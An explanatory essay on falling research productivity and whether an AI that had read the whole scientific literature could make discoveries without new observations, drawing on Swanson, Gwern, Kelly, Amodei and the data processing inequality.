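In 2020 Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured research productivity by dividing the growth rate of some output by the number of researchers working on it. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years for decades, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also found falling research productivity in crops and medicine. For the US economy as a whole, research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, halving about every 13 years.

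Agrawal and colleagues point out that this is a demanding measure, because it counts new ideas as a percentage of the existing stock. Suppose that 10 scientists add 5 ideas to a stock of 100, and that later 50 scientists add 50 ideas to a stock of 1,000. The stock grows by 5 per cent both times, but the second time it takes five times as many scientists, so productivity by this measure has fallen by 80 per cent. However, each scientist now produces one idea instead of half an idea, so by that simpler measure ideas have become easier to find.

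So the decline doesn't show that ideas are running out. The same decline would occur with an unlimited supply of Jones's recipes, because each improvement is a smaller proportion of what people already have.

### Exhausted or unread?

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University (not the Jones behind the model of recipes), proposed another explanation in 2009, the "burden of knowledge". As knowledge accumulates, new researchers must study for longer or specialise more narrowly. Both reduce their capacity for invention, and narrower specialists have to work in larger teams. As he expected, US inventors in the last quarter of the twentieth century were getting older at their first patent, changing fields less often and working in bigger teams. He also found that the age at which Nobel prizewinners and great inventors did their most important work rose by about six years over the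 century.

These trends could have other causes. Expensive equipment requires larger teams, and competition for jobs delays careers. The collapse of the Soviet Union allowed a cleaner test, because Soviet mathematics suddenly became available in the West. Ajay Agrawal, Avi Goldfarb and Florenta Teodoridis reported in 2016 that teams then grew more in the branches of mathematics where Soviet researchers had been strong than in others. Equipment can't explain that difference in theoretical mathematics. The result supports the link between more knowledge and bigger teams, but doesn't show how many ideas people miss because they can't read everything.

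If unread literature is the main problem, old ingredients should still contain good combinations, and better reading should find them without any new data. To check this, a program could rank combinations of ingredients that were all known by 1990, and a laboratory could test the top 100 alongside 100 that include something discovered since 2015. If the old combinations did about as well, the old ingredients would not be exhausted. If they did much worse, it would suggest that the obvious combinations had probably been found already and that new ingredients matter more. The program would need to cover the older literature as thoroughly as the newer, or a poor result for old ingredients might only reflect poor predictions.

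Some results already favour the unread explanation in particular fields. GPT-6 Astra proved Erdős problem 548 from old mathematics, and Ai2's Theorizer wrote better theories when it had papers to read. But the proof could be checked exactly and the theories were about AI, where tests are easy to run, and neither result gives a rate for biology or engineering.

The history of computer chips seems to support Charles Jones's explanation. Chip designers share a single goal and know each other's work well, so too much reading is probably not the main reason that 18 times as many researchers are needed. More likely, the easier ways of shrinking a transistor were found first. Comparing fields could test the two explanations more generally. If reading is what slows researchers down, productivity should fall fastest where the literature has grown fastest, even among fields that have tried similar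 numbers of designs. If the difficulty is beating the best existing design, productivity should depend on the number of designs tried, however much researchers have to read. The literature and the number of designs tried usually grow together, so the most informative fields would be ones where a robotic laboratory has suddenly multiplied the number of tests while the literature has stayed about the same size.

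## Would a machine that had read everything still need new observations?

A machine that had read everything would still need new observations to answer most questions about the physical world, because reasoning can't add facts that the record doesn't contain. People mostly disagree about how much the machine could discover before reaching that limit. Some expect a great many discoveries from connecting published findings, and others expect reasoning to stall quickly without experiments.

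### Swanson's argument applied to language models

Swanson thought specialization in science had probably left "innumerable pairs of logically related, mutually isolated literatures". Elicit's *Looking for Hidden Gems in Scientific Literature* (2025), an essay from a company that makes a research tool, quotes this passage and applies it to language models. Swanson needed weeks or months of reading to connect magnesium with migraine, and Elicit suggests a model could try billions of pairings in perhaps a few hours. It also acknowledges that literature-based discovery has produced few confirmed findings so far.

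Elicit uses creativity researcher Margaret Boden's distinction between combining known ideas, exploring an existing set of concepts and inventing new concepts. It thinks models can combine and explore, but it had seen no model invent a concept on the scale of the periodic table. The periodic table is a good example for Swanson's side, because Dmitri Mendeleev built it in 1869 mainly from known atomic weights and chemical properties. He used it to predict several missing elements, and chemists found the first of them, gallium, in 1875.

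Some Are Useful's *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* argues that text alone reveals only which words occur together more often than chance predicts. The argument is sound for word embeddings, since Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014 that Word2vec approximately compresses a table of pointwise mutual information scores, which measure this. The essay extends the argument to language models, which is doubtful because papers also report what happened when somebody intervened, and a model that can follow such a report can reason from it. GPT-6 Astra's proof of Erdős problem 548 is also hard to explain as a count of words that occur together.

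Some Are Useful also points out that Swanson had Raynaud's disease and frequent migraines. His own health therefore probably helped him choose which literatures to search, though he couldn't have learned from it what fish oil does to blood.

### Patel's question

Dwarkesh Patel, an AI podcast host, asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, why language models had memorised so much but had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel thought a moderately intelligent person who remembered that much would notice, for example, that two things cause the same symptom and that this suggests a cure. According to Noah Carl, Amodei replied that he wasn't sure, but that larger models would change this.

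The economist Tyler Cowen joked in 2023, "I think they have, we just haven't asked them." He was less sure in February 2025, when he reported in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* that Patel had received no good answers.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen proposed an answer in *LLM Daydreaming*. Developers normally freeze a model after training, so it can't learn from its own work, and it does nothing until somebody gives it a task. People, by contrast, keep thinking in the background, and an idea can come to them years after they learned the facts behind it. Gwern suggests imitating this with a loop:

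1. Pick two facts or concepts at random from a store.
2. Ask a model to look for a connection that isn't obvious.
3. Ask a second model to judge whether the connection is new, coherent and useful.
4. Add the good ones to the store, so that later rounds can build on them.

Nearly all the pairs would be worthless. Gwern guesses, by analogy with the brain, that this background search might cost up to 20 times as much as the work users request, and calls the extra cost a "daydreaming tax". Few customers would pay it for an occasional insight.

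Finding a good judge of the connections is probably harder than paying for the search. If considering a pair cost a tenth of a cent, all 500 billion pairs of medical concepts would cost $500 million, which a large company could afford. But a judge that wrongly accepted 1 in 1,000 worthless pairs would let through about 500 million. The programmer Sean Goedecke tried to build such a system with models including o3 and GPT-4.1, and found that simply asking them for connections between two ideas didn't work very well.

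### What the findings of 2026 change

Patel's premise is no longer true in mathematics, where models have solved problems that specialists had worked on for decades. The findings from stored data are less clear. A program recognised 33 forgotten compounds as MXenes. Claude found the ART system, but nobody knows yet what it does, and a Danish group had apparently found it first. None of these findings is a cure shown to work in patients, which is what Patel had in mind.

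The successes also don't show that Gwern was right about what models lacked. If the models were frozen while they worked, as models in use normally are, they didn't need continual learning. The extensive searching behind Astra's Erdős proofs and Anthropic's ART system fits his argument better, but people had chosen the problem or the kind of enzyme to look for, so the models weren't pairing random facts. Part of what was missing was somebody to ask the question and pay for the answer, which is closer to Cowen's joke.

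### Thinkism

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that enough intelligence can solve a problem by itself. In *Thinkism* (2008), on his blog The Technium, he argued against this belief, criticising a scenario in which a machine smarter than people cracks protein folding within hours, orders proteins by email and builds advanced nanotechnology within days.

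Kelly argues that nobody can work out how cells age just by reading and thinking about every paper, because the papers don't contain enough of the right data and "thinking about the potential data will not yield the correct data." Experiments on living things take days, months or years, however fast the experimenter thinks. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a collider. Kelly accepts that a machine could speed up science considerably, but expects the pace of the physical world to limit how much.

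Protein folding gives evidence for both answers. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements do, so computation did most of a job that people had expected to require experiments. But DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over several decades. According to StationLM's *Michael Nielsen*, a summary of a 2026 interview with the physicist, AlphaFold is mainly a story about acquiring data.

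A reader of Kelly's essay objected that scientists now have detailed digital models of parts of the world, and that experimenting on a model is a form of thinking. This is true, and simulations can save many laboratory experiments, but a simulation only works out the consequences of what its designers put into it. If they left out an enzyme because nobody had discovered it, the simulated cell will lack it too.

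The Technium's *The Thinkism Fallacy*, a later version of the argument, adds imagination, perseverance and intuition to the things that intelligence needs. This weakens the argument, because a machine might have those qualities but can't reason its way to a measurement that nobody has made.

The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan contrasted chess with medical research in a talk on *AI as Normal Technology*, a paper he wrote with Sayash Kapoor. Human chess players were limited by how much they could compute, so faster computers overtook them. In medical research the obstacle is missing knowledge, and Narayanan argues that AI now has to learn by doing. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, in which he and Kapoor restate their thesis, adds that many limits on the power of AI lie outside the systems, and that they should.

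The rules of chess contain everything a player needs, as axioms do in mathematics, but medicine depends on observations. Medical knowledge can be missing because nobody has made the necessary observation, or because somebody has and the people who need it haven't read it. Swanson's fish oil case was of the second kind until the trial, so the contrast with chess doesn't show how much of medicine's missing knowledge is already in print.

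### Amodei's list of limits

Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) rejects both the instant transformation that Kelly mocked and the view that greater intelligence would add very little. He imagines millions of copies of a model smarter than Nobel prizewinners. Their remaining limits would include the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, laws and other human constraints, and the laws of physics.

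His example of missing data is particle physics, where theorists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. For complexity, he mentions chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, it grows about 1,000-fold in 20 days, so making the starting measurements 1,000 times as precise would extend the forecast by only about 20 days. Better data would therefore help little in such a system, though slightly more than better reasoning.

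Even so, Amodei predicts that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He thinks hundreds of major discoveries are waiting for scientists who are better at connecting what biologists already know. His main example is CRISPR. Biologists had known of it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes.

The history of CRISPR fits his point about missing data better, because nobody could make sense of the repeats until biologists had sequenced more phages. In 2008, a year after experiments confirmed the repeats' role in immunity, Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer suggested that a system that could cut chosen DNA might be useful outside bacteria. By 2012, Emmanuelle Charpentier, Jennifer Doudna and their colleagues had done the laboratory work still needed to find all the parts and show that people could program them. A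 perfect reader might have saved some time between these steps, but far less than 25 years.

Amodei's forecast also depends on new experiments. He describes AI as a biologist that designs experiments and directs robots or people to run them, rather than as a tool for analysing data. He expects progress to become about 10 times as fast but doubts it could become 100 times as fast, because some experiments must be done in sequence and each takes time.

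### The limit in symbols

Information theory makes part of Kelly's argument exact. Let W be the true answer to some question about the world, R the record, and O whatever a machine produces from the record. The mutual information between W and R is the amount by which knowing R reduces uncertainty about W, in bits:

I(W; R) = H(W) − H(W | R),

where H(W) is the uncertainty before anyone reads the record and H(W | R) is the average uncertainty afterwards. If the machine learns about W only through R, then

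I(W; O) ≤ I(W; R).

This is the data processing inequality. It says that no computation on the record can provide more information about the world than the record holds. The proof takes two lines. The information that R and O together give about W can be split in either order:

I(W; R) + I(W; O | R) = I(W; O) + I(W; R | O).

Once R is known, O adds nothing about W, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right can't be negative, so I(W; O) can't exceed I(W; R).

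Suppose a drug is equally likely to work or not, and the record contains a single study of a kind that gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time. The study provides about 0.28 bits of information about whether the drug works. However many times a machine rereads the study or debates it with copies of itself, it still has at most 0.28 bits and can't be right more than 80 per cent of the time. If the record fails the two-worlds test, it provides 0 bits.

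The inequality assumes that the record is the machine's only source. A robot that runs an experiment adds another source, and so does a user whose question contains a hint from unpublished work, as may have happened with the co-scientist.

### Why the limit leaves room

The inequality ignores how much computation it takes to extract information that is already in the data. The product of two large prime numbers contains all the information needed to recover them, because no other pair of primes has the same product. Multiplying them takes a tiny fraction of a second, but in 2020 a team needed the equivalent of about 2,700 years on one processor core to recover the two primes behind a 250-digit number.

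Some information has probably been in the record for years, but a reader may need to combine ten papers from ten fields, or reprocess petabytes of DNA sequences, to use it. In 2020 Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed a measure of "usable" information, which depends on what a reader with limited computing power can extract. Processing, such as translating a paper, correcting an index or proving an intermediate theorem, can increase usable information, although it can't increase mutual information.

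The inequality doesn't show how much more a better reader would find. Calculating I(W; R) would require knowing how often each possible record occurs with each possible truth, which nobody knows. Each discovery made from the record shows that it held at least that much information, but a failure to find more may mean only that the reader wasn't good enough.

The size of the literature puts an upper bound on the information it holds, but that bound is too loose to show whether new observations are needed. By Claude Shannon's estimate of roughly one bit per letter of English, 40 million abstracts of 1,500 letters would hold about 60 billion bits. If 1 medical pair in 1,000 is real, the uncertainty about each pair is about 0.011 bits, and settling all 500 billion pairs would take about 6 billion bits. The abstracts could therefore hold ten times the information needed or almost none of it, since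 most of their bits may concern wording and other subjects.

### Stock and flow

Even if the record holds many undiscovered findings, reading it might bring only a temporary burst of discoveries. On this argument, reading uses up the stock of findings, while new instruments and experiments add to it.

Suppose the record holds 1,000 undiscovered findings, new observations add 30 a year, and people discover 3 per cent of the stock each year. They find 30 a year, so the stock stays the same. A machine then raises the rate of discovery to 20 per cent. It finds 200 in the first year, but only about 48 in the eleventh, because the stock has shrunk. The stock eventually settles at 150, and the machine finds 30 a year, as people did before. The machine has brought forward 850 discoveries without changing the long-run number found each year.

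One reply, from Gwern, is that the possible combinations of existing ideas are hard to exhaust. But by the data processing inequality, ideas derived from the record add no information about the world beyond what the record already contains, however many of them the machine feeds back into its store. They can make the remaining information easier to reach, as an intermediate theorem does. They can also suggest many new designs for drugs or materials, but somebody has to test those designs.

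A stronger reply is that old data gain value when new data arrive. Suppose that one archive records how a coin landed in London and another how a coin landed in Tokyo, and that the question is whether they landed the same way. Either archive alone gives 0 bits about the answer, and together they give 1. In symbols, with N for the new data,

I(W; R, N) = I(W; N) + I(W; R | N),

and the last term can be larger than I(W; R). The CRISPR spacers became informative in this way when other biologists sequenced the phages they matched. A new observation can therefore add more to the stock than its own contents, and a pair of topics that gave nothing last year may be worth checking again. Gwern recommends such rechecking for a different reason, which is that the mind doing the checking changes.

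New theories can have a similar effect. In May 1795 astronomers in Paris twice recorded Neptune and took it for a star. Calculations based on the movement of Uranus led to the planet's discovery in 1846, and Sears Cook Walker then traced one of these observations and used it to work out Neptune's orbit more accurately. Calculating the orbit of such a slow-moving planet requires positions recorded over a long period, and no new telescope could have supplied a position from 1795.

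New data can also make old data redundant, because a better instrument often measures the same thing more accurately. Old records keep their value mainly when they describe something that has since changed or disappeared.

The simple model also treats the flow as fixed, but a machine that reads well could increase it by helping scientists choose experiments and design instruments. If additions doubled from 30 to 60 a year, discoveries would eventually double too. Amodei's hopes for biology rest mostly on this kind of increase, because he thinks that about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter cells, drives more than half of the field's progress. In some fields, such as protein sequencing, instruments already produce data faster than anyone can examine them, so the stock of unnoticed findings may be growing even as machines search it.
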